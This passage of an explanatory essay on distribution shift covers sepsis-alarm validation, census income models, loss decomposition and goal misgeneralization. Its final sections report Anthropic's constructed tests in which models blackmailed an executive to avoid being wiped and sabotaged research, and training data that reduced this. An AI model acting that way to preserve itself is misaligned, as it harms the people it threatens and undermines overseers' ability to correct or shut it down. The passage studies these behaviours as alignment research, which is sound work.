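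The same model, tested on the same patients, gets different results depending on how sepsis is defined. Epic and the hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. A smaller share of its alerts was correct under SEP-1, at least partly because fewer patients meet that definition. A hospital that bought the alarm to improve its official quality figures could reasonably judge it differently from one that bought it to treat patients early.

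The AUROC of 0.89 also depends on which patients are in the test. Two thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below someone seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The 2021 Michigan evaluation covered only admitted patients, so comparing its 0.63 with 0.89 greatly overstates how much the model has improved.

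Dutta and colleagues also repeated the check for leakage and reported no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. But their version of Sepsis-3 set the onset at the first culture or dose of antibiotics, so the main result already left out scores from after those events. Excluding them again could hardly have made a difference. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. However, a separate measure of how often alerts are right rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests this restriction also changed the mix of patients. The effect of leakage is therefore unclear. The small losses at the other four health systems are better evidence that it has become a minor problem.

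### How much local training helped

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson says the current model's "built-in localization capabilities" are meant to address the variation between hospitals, and points to the validation at four health systems. But that validation found large differences between sites even after all of them had trained the model locally. Wong and colleagues also say they can't say how the model would have performed without fine-tuning.

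No published study seems to have run the general and local forms of version 2 on the same patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), is the nearest substitute. It reports a test of the general form at Tufts Medicine, a group of three Boston-area hospitals, from August to October 2024. Mass General Brigham had tested its local form a few months earlier. Staff did not see the scores in either test.

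| | Tufts, general form | Mass General Brigham, local form |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis (Sepsis-3) | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that caught about 60% of cases | 14.5% | 20% |

Local training may not explain why the AUROC was 0.03 higher and there were fewer false alarms, because the two groups of patients differed and so did the methods. For patients with sepsis, the Tufts researchers used only scores from the eight hours before onset, and they measured organ failure with a simpler checklist. The AUROC also ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 among the four health systems with locally trained models, so a difference of 0.03 could easily have nothing to do with training.

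Other evidence also suggests that the general form had not lost much performance at Tufts. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.84–0.88 at the three health systems whose records it had used to develop version 2. Assuming Tufts was not one of them, the general form did about as well at a new group of hospitals as at the original three systems, so local training had little loss to recover.

This may not be true everywhere. Lichtner applied a different sepsis model, trained on intensive-care records from the United States, to patients in Berlin without retraining it. Its AUROC was 0.84 on the American data and 0.67 on the German data. Some of that drop may have come from the labels, because the German records had no laboratory cultures and Lichtner had to infer infections from antibiotics alone. Still, local training probably helps a general model more when the new hospital is in another country with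 different patients and treatment practices.

Two other AUROCs from the Boston studies could make local training look far more effective than it was. When the researchers judged every score separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 for the general form and 0.84 for the local one. However, Tuttle and colleagues calculated the general form's AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which gives a model no credit for scoring higher at times when sepsis is common, such as soon after arrival. Dutta and colleagues seem to have analysed all the local form's scores together, so their model would get that credit.

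By the stricter method, the general form produced 24 false alerts for every correct one. Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to reduce this burden. When the Tufts researchers simulated silencing for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

The evidence suggests that most of the improvement since version 1 came from the new labels, inputs and type of model, and that local training added a smaller amount, which nobody has measured. A hospital could measure it without any risk to patients by running both forms of version 2 silently for a few months, with the same design and inputs, and comparing their scores for the same people. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, so many hospitals could run this test. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

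### Representative data as a legal duty

The European Union is making matched data a legal requirement for some AI systems. Article 10(3) of its AI Act requires the data for training, validating and testing a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Under Article 10(4), developers must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

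In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British medical device regulators included a similar principle in their joint guidance on machine learning in medical devices. Under this principle, study participants and datasets should represent the patients for whom the device is intended. Unlike Article 10, it is not binding.

The AI Act refers to a system's intended purpose, which supports a strict reading of "representative". If an alarm is meant to warn staff before they suspect sepsis, its training data should show patients as they were before anyone suspected it. A regulator could instead read the word as requiring only that the data match the patients and hospitals where the alarm is used. Retraining version 1 at Michigan would have largely met that looser standard, even with the doctors' orders still in the data.

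## Income predictions moved from one state to another

The sepsis studies could rarely separate the effects of new patients, new labels and a new model. Census records make these effects easier to separate. People in every US state and Puerto Rico answer the same questions in the American Community Survey, so researchers can train a model on answers from one place and test it on answers from another without changing the form of the data.

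A common task is to predict whether someone's income is above $50,000. *Explanation Shift* (2023) describes a version whose data cover people over 16 who reported an income of at least $100. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a gradient-boosted tree model on Californians, using nine items about each person, such as education, occupation and working hours. The model was 81.4% accurate in California and 71.8% accurate in Puerto Rico.

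In this dataset, 89.4% of people in Puerto Rico had incomes of $50,000 or less, compared with 58.9% in California. If the test records had the same mix, always predicting $50,000 or less would have been wrong for only about 11% of people in Puerto Rico, compared with the model's 28% error rate. Most of the model's mistakes must then have been predictions of more than $50,000 for people who didn't earn that much, because too few people did to account for the errors.

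There are two obvious explanations. People in Puerto Rico may have different jobs and education from Californians, which would give the model unfamiliar or difficult cases. Or people with the same jobs and education may earn less there. Training data with better coverage of occupations could fix the first problem but not the second.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a way to measure how much each explanation contributes. To see whether the same record leads to more errors in a new state, researchers need people with that record in both states. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the states over a "shared" population of the kinds of record that are common in both.

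Let p(x) be how common record x is in the old state, which supplied the training data, and q(x) how common it is in the new one. The shared population gives each record a weight proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is zero if the record is missing from either state. Now let E_old(x) and E_new(x) be the model's error rates on people with record x in each state. The total rise in error is the sum of three differences:

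- **Harder familiar cases:** the average of E_old over the shared population, minus its average over the old state.
- **Changed relation:** the average of E_new over the shared population, minus the average of E_old over the same population.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** the average of E_new over the new state, minus its average over the shared population.

The shared averages cancel when the differences are added, leaving the error in the new state minus the error in the old one.

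Here is an invented example with three kinds of worker.

| Invented workers | Share of old state | Share of new state | Share of shared population | Error in old state | Error in new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 75% | 25% | 60% | 5% | 12% |
| Shop owners | 25% | 25% | 40% | 25% | 32% |
| Farm workers | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 26% |

The model's error rises from 10% in the old state to 24% in the new one. The population shared by both states has a larger proportion of shop owners than the old state, and their incomes are harder to predict. With the old state's error rates, the model's error over this shared population would be 13%, so the larger share of harder cases accounts for 3 points of the rise. With the new state's error rates, it would be 20%, so the changed relation between people's characteristics and their incomes accounts for another 7 points. The last 4 points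 come from farm workers, whom the model never saw in training.

The boundary between harder familiar cases and unfamiliar inputs is partly arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. They could also have defined the shared population by the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Office workers and shop owners would then each make up half of it, and the split would be 5, 7 and 2 points instead of 3, 7 and 4. The changed relation still accounts for 7 points because the error rate rose by the same amount in both groups, which won't usually happen. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the choice of definition made little difference to their conclusions.

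Real records have too many combinations of answers for a table like this, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate which state a record came from. They give an old-state record more weight if it could easily have come from the new state, and a new-state record more weight if it could easily have come from the old one. The method needs correct answers for some people in the new state, but fewer than training a new model there would.

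### A different remedy for each part

If accuracy drops because the new state has more of the familiar cases that the model often gets wrong, an engineer can give those cases more weight in training, as with the rare Waterbirds groups. If it drops because the inputs are unfamiliar, the training data has no examples to reweight, so the engineer has to collect some. If the relation between people's recorded details and their income has changed, the engineer needs income data from the new state, or a missing variable that explains why similar people have different incomes.

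Cai and colleagues tested this on models that predict whether someone has a job. They introduced each fault themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

| Fault | Main source of the loss | Remedy | Accuracy in use, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many people aged 25 or under in training | Shifted inputs, including harder familiar cases | Reweight the existing records | 69%, 80% |
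| Only people aged 25 or under in training | Unfamiliar inputs | Add people of all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Trained in West Virginia without education records, used in Maryland | Changed relation | Add education records | 61%, 70% |

The Maryland case shows how leaving information out of the records can make a relation appear to change. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. If the records omit education, two people with identical records can have different chances of having a job, even if education has the same effect in both states. Adding education to the West Virginia records fixed the model without any training data from Maryland.

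Trying to make the inputs match can also reduce one source of loss while increasing another. Cai and colleagues examined a classifier of land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. A method called DANN trains a network so that its internal representations of old and new images are hard to tell apart. It reduced the loss from shifted inputs, but increased the loss that arises when the same representation no longer corresponds to the same land use. The network was no more accurate on new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

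### Which moves changed the relation

Liu and colleagues used the decomposition to compare many real moves. The table shows seven they selected to illustrate different kinds of shift. In the last column, R² measures how well accuracy in the original setting predicts accuracy in the new one, across 22 methods with 200 configurations each. It ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

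| Prediction | Move | Accuracy lost, in points | Share of loss from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address a year ago | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
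| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

(The paper's chart for Puerto Rico shows a loss of 9.6 points rather than 10.3.)

The two moves that mainly changed the inputs both stayed within one state. For the move from younger to older Californians, the researchers made younger people 80% of the training data and 20% of the test data. In the five moves to a different place, most of the loss in performance came from a change in the relation between the inputs and income.

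Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of places or periods in total. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the loss in 87% (the paper's introduction gives 80%). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an expanded version last revised in 2025, covers 172 pairs in eight datasets. Changed relations were again the most common kind of shift.

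Liu and colleagues suspect that this happens because tables of data leave out important causes. Nine facts about a worker, for example, leave out local wages, politics and much else that affects income. A photograph of a sheep usually contains everything needed to recognise the animal, wherever it was taken, so the result may not apply to images. The datasets also cover only economic and transport data.

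Moving between demographic groups in one dataset had much less effect on the relation. Models trained on the largest group, such as white men, and tested on the smallest, such as non-white women, made few more errors than the best models for the smallest group.

### Finding what the California model lacked

To find the cause of the errors in Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues fitted a separate income model to each place over the shared population and looked for the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. They summarised the result with a small decision tree, which showed the largest differences for people with a college education in occupations such as management, finance, law and education.

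These jobs often depend on communication, so the researchers guessed that language mattered. Most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish, and the nine items did not include English proficiency. The census had recorded it, so the researchers added it and retrained the model on Californians. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, while accuracy in California hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the missing item caused much of the loss. But the repaired model was probably still less accurate than one that always answered "no". Adding the same item did not significantly help models moved from California to South Dakota, so it did not make the relation stable everywhere.

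The researchers also added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the training data. Choosing them from the group with the largest disagreement helped more than choosing them at random. The researchers describe this result as preliminary.

Adding training data from a different place can make a model less accurate. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) describes a model that predicts incomes in Texas, trained on a limited number of people from California and a growing number from Puerto Rico. As more people from Puerto Rico were added, the model's error first fell and then rose, even with importance weights that made the inputs resemble those in Texas. Such weights can adjust the mix of people in the data, but they don't correct for similar people earning different amounts in different places.

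Wang and colleagues compared 45 training methods and found that those designed to withstand distribution shifts did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the way researchers chose its settings mattered more. In the earlier study, choosing settings with a small labelled sample from Puerto Rico substantially improved several kinds of method.

### Dividing the loss among several changes

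A new hospital may have both new scanners and doctors who label images differently, and changes like these can interact. In the invented sheep photographs, the grass rule lost 2 points of accuracy when sheep became rarer, 25 when grass became more common in photographs without sheep, and 47 when both changed.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide such a total by averaging over every order in which the changes could happen. Making sheep rarer costs 2 points if it happens first and 22 if it happens second, an average of 12. Making grass more common costs 25 or 45 points, an average of 35. The two averages add up to 47. With n changes, the share of change i is

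φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ D(A and i) − D(A) ]

where A runs over every set of the other changes, |A| is the number of changes in the set, and D is the loss when only those changes have happened.

The result is a rule for dividing up the loss, and it does not predict how much a repair would recover. Restoring only the original frequency of sheep would let the grass rule regain 22 points, not 12.

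Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to models in *Why did the Model Fail?*. Their method assumes that each mechanism producing the data can change separately. For instance, one mechanism might determine who visits a hospital, and another how their symptoms relate to a diagnosis. Researchers seldom have data in which only one mechanism has changed, so they reweight existing records to imitate each combination of changes. The method needs a correct diagram of which variables affect which others, and labelled data from both settings.

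*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to separate the effects of scanners and annotators. The researchers trained networks to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans of 53 patients from four hospitals, with outlines by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained the networks on one annotator's outlines and tested them against another's. In a second, they trained the networks on scans from three hospitals and tested them on scans from the fourth. They measured performance by the Dice score, which is 100% when two outlines overlap perfectly.

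| Intended change | Loss attributed to annotation, in points | Loss attributed to scanning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| New annotator | 7.4 ± 8.9 | 1.6 ± 7.1 |
| New hospital | 2.6 ± 5.8 | 6.5 ± 9.1 |

In both experiments, the method attributed most of the loss to the change the researchers had intended. But the results varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any one case. The method also attributed some of the loss to the other mechanism, perhaps because the annotators had labelled different sets of patients or changed their habits over time. When the loss was measured by F1 instead, the method attributed 8.4 points to annotation in the hospital experiment, more than half of the 14.2 it attributed to scanning.

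A new hospital can also have different patients. The method attributed losses only to scanning or annotation, so it would have counted the effect of different patients under one of those two. Gordaliza and colleagues say future work should test the method on artificial data where the true causes are known.

### Looking for responsible training examples

Influence estimates are meant to trace a prediction to individual training examples by measuring how much it would change if one of them were removed. Suppose a model predicts someone's chance of a high income from the 20 people in its training data with the same record. If 12 of them have high incomes, the model predicts 60%. Without one of the 12, it would predict 11 out of 19, or 58%, so that person's influence on the prediction is about 2 percentage points.

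Retraining a large model once for every example would take too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore used an approximation. If z is a training example and t is a test case, removing z changes the loss on t by about

(1/n) × g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and g(z) and g(t) describe how the loss on each case would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the fitted model. An example has a large influence if removing it would change the model in a way that greatly affects the loss on the test case.

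The approximation assumes that the model is at a minimum of the training loss and would move only slightly from it. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the approximation was often inaccurate for deeper networks.

Even exact measures of each example's influence can miss a cause that many examples share. The horse classifier learned the photographer's tag from many pictures, so removing any one of them would probably have changed little, but removing all the tags would have removed the shortcut. Influence estimates also cannot identify information that the data lack. The Californian data lacked information about English, and no single record was responsible for that. The method can still help find mislabelled or unusual examples, although in Adebayo and colleagues' user test it did little to help people recognise the faulty dog classifier.

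### What matching can rule out

The three-part decomposition shows how matched data help trace a loss in performance to its cause. If the inputs have the same distribution in training and in use, p(x) equals q(x) for every record. The shared population then has that distribution too, so the losses from harder familiar cases and from unfamiliar inputs are exactly zero.

Suppose a team in the invented example found farm workers in the old state and built a set of training and test records with the new state's mix of occupations. Suppose the model misclassified 19% of these farm workers and its other error rates stayed the same. The test error would rise from 10% to 17%, and the error in use would still be 24%. The remaining 7-point gap would come entirely from a changed relation. The team could then check whether the two states recorded income differently or whether the records left out something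 important.

If the team also matched the relation, by training on labelled data from people in the new state, there should be no systematic gap between test and use. Any remaining error would come from bad labels, missing information, too little data, or a model poorly suited to the task. Some of that error might be unavoidable. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) points out that a new setting can be harder to predict even for an ideal model fitted to it.

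Matching the inputs would have helped little in Puerto Rico, where differences in the inputs accounted for only about a tenth of the loss. Engineers may also not know in advance which kind of shift to expect, which is why *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) uses moves between states as a stress test. A team that matches all nine recorded items may still not know whether the unrecorded ones match.

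The strongest objection is that matched data doesn't fully determine what a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained groups of models in the same way on the same data, often changing only the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting numbers. The models did about equally well on tests that resembled their training data but behaved differently when conditions changed. For example, networks that graded eye disease equally well in images from familiar cameras varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers found similar problems in language models and in predictions from health records.

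Matched training data therefore don't determine which of several equally successful rules a model learns. If two networks are trained on the same pictures and only one fails on a new camera, the pictures alone can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' results also support this, since accuracy in California poorly predicted accuracy in Puerto Rico, but the evidence is weaker because their models also differed in type and settings.

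The objection does not affect the arithmetic of the decomposition, but it limits what an engineer can conclude from a single model. Retraining the model several times with different seeds would help, because a failure that recurs every time probably comes from the data or the training method, whereas one that appears in only some runs depends at least partly on chance.

### Tracing a shift before the answers arrive

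In the examples so far, researchers knew the correct answers for the new state. But a bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it can't calculate its model's error rate until then. Engineers often watch for changes in the model's inputs instead.

*Explanation Shift* compares how much each input contributes to a model's predictions in different places. Its income model was trained on 2014 data from California. In the 2018 data, these contributions had changed least in California and most in Kansas, where place of birth, race and working hours contributed differently. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) extends the approach to other census tasks. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to explain changes in a model's predictions, and its tests include 250 shifts between states and years. These methods can show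 where a model behaves differently, but the changed predictions may be correct.

One can also estimate the error by reweighting old records with known answers until their inputs resemble the new ones. This works only if the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same. In the invented example, the old records contain no farm workers, so the engineer would reweight only the office workers and shop owners, giving the two groups equal weight. The estimated error would be 15%, but the true error is 24%.

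A fault in the software that prepares the data can also distort such estimates. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. If the records suddenly show less listening, customers may have lost interest, or the software may have failed to match some of them to their listening history and recorded their listening as zero. More customers will leave if they have lost interest, but a matching failure doesn't change their behaviour.

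The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines how many departing customers it finds with how often its warnings are right. The table shows the average error in these estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimal transport, the alternative to reweighting, pairs each new record with a similar old one and assumes the correct answer has not changed.

| What changed | Assume no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
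|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software entered zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for one cause, but did worse than assuming no change when the other cause or both were present. Leest and colleagues therefore use records of how the software ran, which show problems such as failed matches or outdated tables, to reproduce its faults on old data with known answers. They reproduce the change in customers separately and then combine the two. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

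*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, proposes a way to organise such searches. Engineers would draw a map of how data flow from the outside world through the software to a decision. They would first find the part of the system where the change appeared, then look for a fault inside it, and consider a change in the outside world if they found none. The paper includes a plan for research, but the method had not been tested.

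Retraining a model for a new place may make it worse at the old one. In *TRACE*, Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on how much the error at the old place could change. The limit depends on how much the inputs differ between the two places, how much the two models' outputs differ, and how well each model's results carry over to new data. In their tests on artificial data and images, a score based on the first two factors was closely related to the actual change in error. But the method assumes that the relation between inputs and answers is the same in both places, which was often untrue in Liu and colleagues' data.

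Unlabelled records may not show a change in the relation between income and a model's inputs. If wages fell in one state while everyone kept the same job, education and working hours, an income model's inputs and predictions would stay the same. Someone would have to find out what at least some of those people earned to detect the change.

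## A language model trained on chat and tested with tools

A system that takes actions can pursue the wrong goal if it has learned the wrong cue, just as an income model can make wrong predictions. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

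When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its makers rewarded. The reward was correct, but going to the coin and going right earned the same reward in training, so nothing in the levels favoured the intended goal.

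The rule "go to the wall" would also have worked. To test whether the agent had learned this rule, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different cue from the part that chooses actions.

An agent that ignores the coin will bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to judge how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

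### How many moved coins are enough

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, moving the coin in up to 20% of the training levels. Moving it in 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent skipped the coin, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. The training levels were still very different from the test, where the coin was always in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

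A few exceptions in the training data do not always stop a model from relying on a misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, 5% of the birds were on the unusual background, and the model still relied on it. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until they made the region quite large.

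Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that rare exceptions can fail to correct a wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops when the agent's average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the intended and wrong goals conflict in no more than 1% of levels, an agent that always pursues the wrong one can still meet this standard. The proof does not show that this will always happen. In CoinRun, with the coin moved in 2% of levels, an agent that always ignored the coin would miss it in only about 0.8% of all levels, but training still mostly corrected the fault.

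Their remedy resembles group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups where a model does worst. It selects levels with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible score. If an agent ignores the cheese, these will be levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the agent gets more practice on them. Nobody has to know the wrong goal in advance. In their experiments, this made agents more likely to learn the right goal, though some still learned the wrong one. The method requires a simulator that can produce levels where the wrong goal leads to a low score, and a reward that is correct in those levels. Both are easy to supply for a maze but much harder for a system that answers email.

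### Blackmail in a constructed test

Anthropic, an American AI company, faced a similar problem with its language model, Claude. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Later training turns it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer.

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of how models behave when they act on their own with tools such as email, instead of chatting with a user. In one fictional scenario, the model has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from emails that it is about to be wiped and that Kyle, who has authority over the wipe, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object, or threaten to expose him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that earlier models chose blackmail in up to 96%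 of runs, the rate for Claude Opus 4.

That figure is a maximum from a situation built to make blackmail tempting, so it does not measure how often Claude would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic calls this kind of harmful action agentic misalignment and found it in models from many developers.

### Three explanations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same research, considered three explanations:

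- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training to improve Claude's abilities.
- The behaviour came from pre-training, and later training had failed to correct it.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's alignment training, which was meant to make it behave well, consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. This had worked for models used mainly for chat, but apparently not for a model acting through tools. In the report's terms, the change from chat to tool use would be a distribution shift.

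To choose between the explanations, Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its later training on a smaller model, concentrating on the alignment data. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and levelled off early. It should have risen if this training had been rewarding blackmail, and kept falling if the training had taught the model how to behave in such situations. The result is fairly good evidence against the first explanation but little evidence about the second, because a run that concentrates on alignment data can't show what the rest of the training does.

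Kutasov and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a small model, and alignment continued to improve. They argue that this counts against the first two explanations. But their tasks targeted harmlessness, so this experiment does not test the effect of training for coding or other abilities either.

Two other experiments support the idea that pre-training plays a role. In a test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often even when the scenario called the AI Claude, and it behaved much worse when the AI had another name. This makes sense if alignment training had taught good behaviour partly as a trait of a character called Claude, and the model otherwise relied on what it had learned about AIs from other texts.

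In the second experiment, the researchers took a model that had only been pre-trained and trained it on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail. This model and a comparison model that had not seen the stories then went through the same general chat training, and the model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often. This is good evidence that story-like text can change how a model acts later, but weaker evidence about where the original behaviour came from, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

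Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly. Testing this directly would require removing such stories from the pre-training data and training again, which would be very expensive. Influence estimates could easily miss a cause spread across thousands of stories.

The researchers are probably right that later training failed to remove the behaviour, but it is less certain that pre-training was its main source. Measuring the blackmail rate after each stage of Claude 4's actual training would test this more directly.

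### Training on near copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on situations like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected the model's responses, kept about 10,000 in which it did not choose the unethical option, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

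One likely reason is that the responses came from the model itself. Sonnet 4 already avoided the harmful action in 78% of test runs, so it may have learned little from many of the examples.

The researchers then kept the same type of scenario but changed the responses. When generating the new responses, they added instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets out a model's role before a conversation starts. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond this way without being told to. The new responses discussed ethics more, and the rate fell to about 3%.

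| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, harmful action avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Both kinds of near-copy data showed the AI avoiding the harmful action, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from something else in the responses. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set gave similar results, which rules out the amount of data as the reason.

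They conclude that the reasons for an action matter more than the action itself. That is plausible, but the instructions also specified particular values, such as honesty and deference to people, so the responses may have differed in their recommendations and tone as well as in the amount of explanation. To isolate the effect of reasons, one could train on the same responses with the explanations removed.

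### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The last row of the table describes much less similar data. In these chats, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, suggests allowing quick automatic action only where it is easy to reverse, and says the people responsible for the grid should decide.

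(Kutasov and colleagues' figures for this dataset are not entirely consistent. Their introduction says that it reduced agentic misalignment to zero. They later say that it matched the improvement from near copies with 28 times less data, which points to the 85-million-token set and its 1%. Their description of a 19-fold difference between 19% and the final result also implies about 1%.)

The 19% rate of misaligned behaviour, barely below the original 22%, comes from an experiment that left out one step of making the dataset. In that step, Claude reread each draft answer beside the relevant part of its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Leaving out a similar step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. The quality of the answers therefore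 mattered far more than the choice of an ethical topic.

Less similar material also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model, so they can't be compared with those in the table. When the researchers later applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a small model, the versions that were better aligned at the start remained better aligned than the others.

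### Tools that the model did not need

Kutasov and colleagues also made the chat training a little more like the test. Most of their original exercises contained a harmful request or an attempt to trick the model into breaking its rules, with little or no system prompt. In the new versions, they left the user's message unchanged but added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, and a person was always present in the conversation.

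When the researchers mixed these exercises with the originals, scores on the three tests improved faster. They call the reduction substantial in the paper's introduction, but in the results section they call the effect small but significant. The experiment supports the idea that a narrow range of training conditions was part of the problem. However, the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have been responsible.

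### What the gap in conditions explained

The model seemed well behaved in chat but did badly when it used tools. Its alignment training contained very little tool use, so the researchers had reason to suspect a gap in the training data. If the training had included many good examples of tool use, they would have had less reason to suspect a gap and more reason to examine the rewards or the examples themselves. This supports the claim that failures are easier to trace when training data match real use.

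But the advice data nearly eliminated the behaviour, even though they were chats without tool use, like most of the training that had failed. The lack of tools was probably not the most important gap. The original training may have lacked good examples of what to do when a goal conflicts with ethical limits, whether or not tools were involved. An engineer who identified the gap only as "no tool use" might have added thousands of ordinary tasks with tools, with little effect.

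The results also show that training data need good responses as well as inputs similar to the test's. The first set of near copies closely matched the test's situations, but its responses were weak examples of good behaviour. With better responses, near copies worked almost as well as the advice on the three tests, though they needed far more data.

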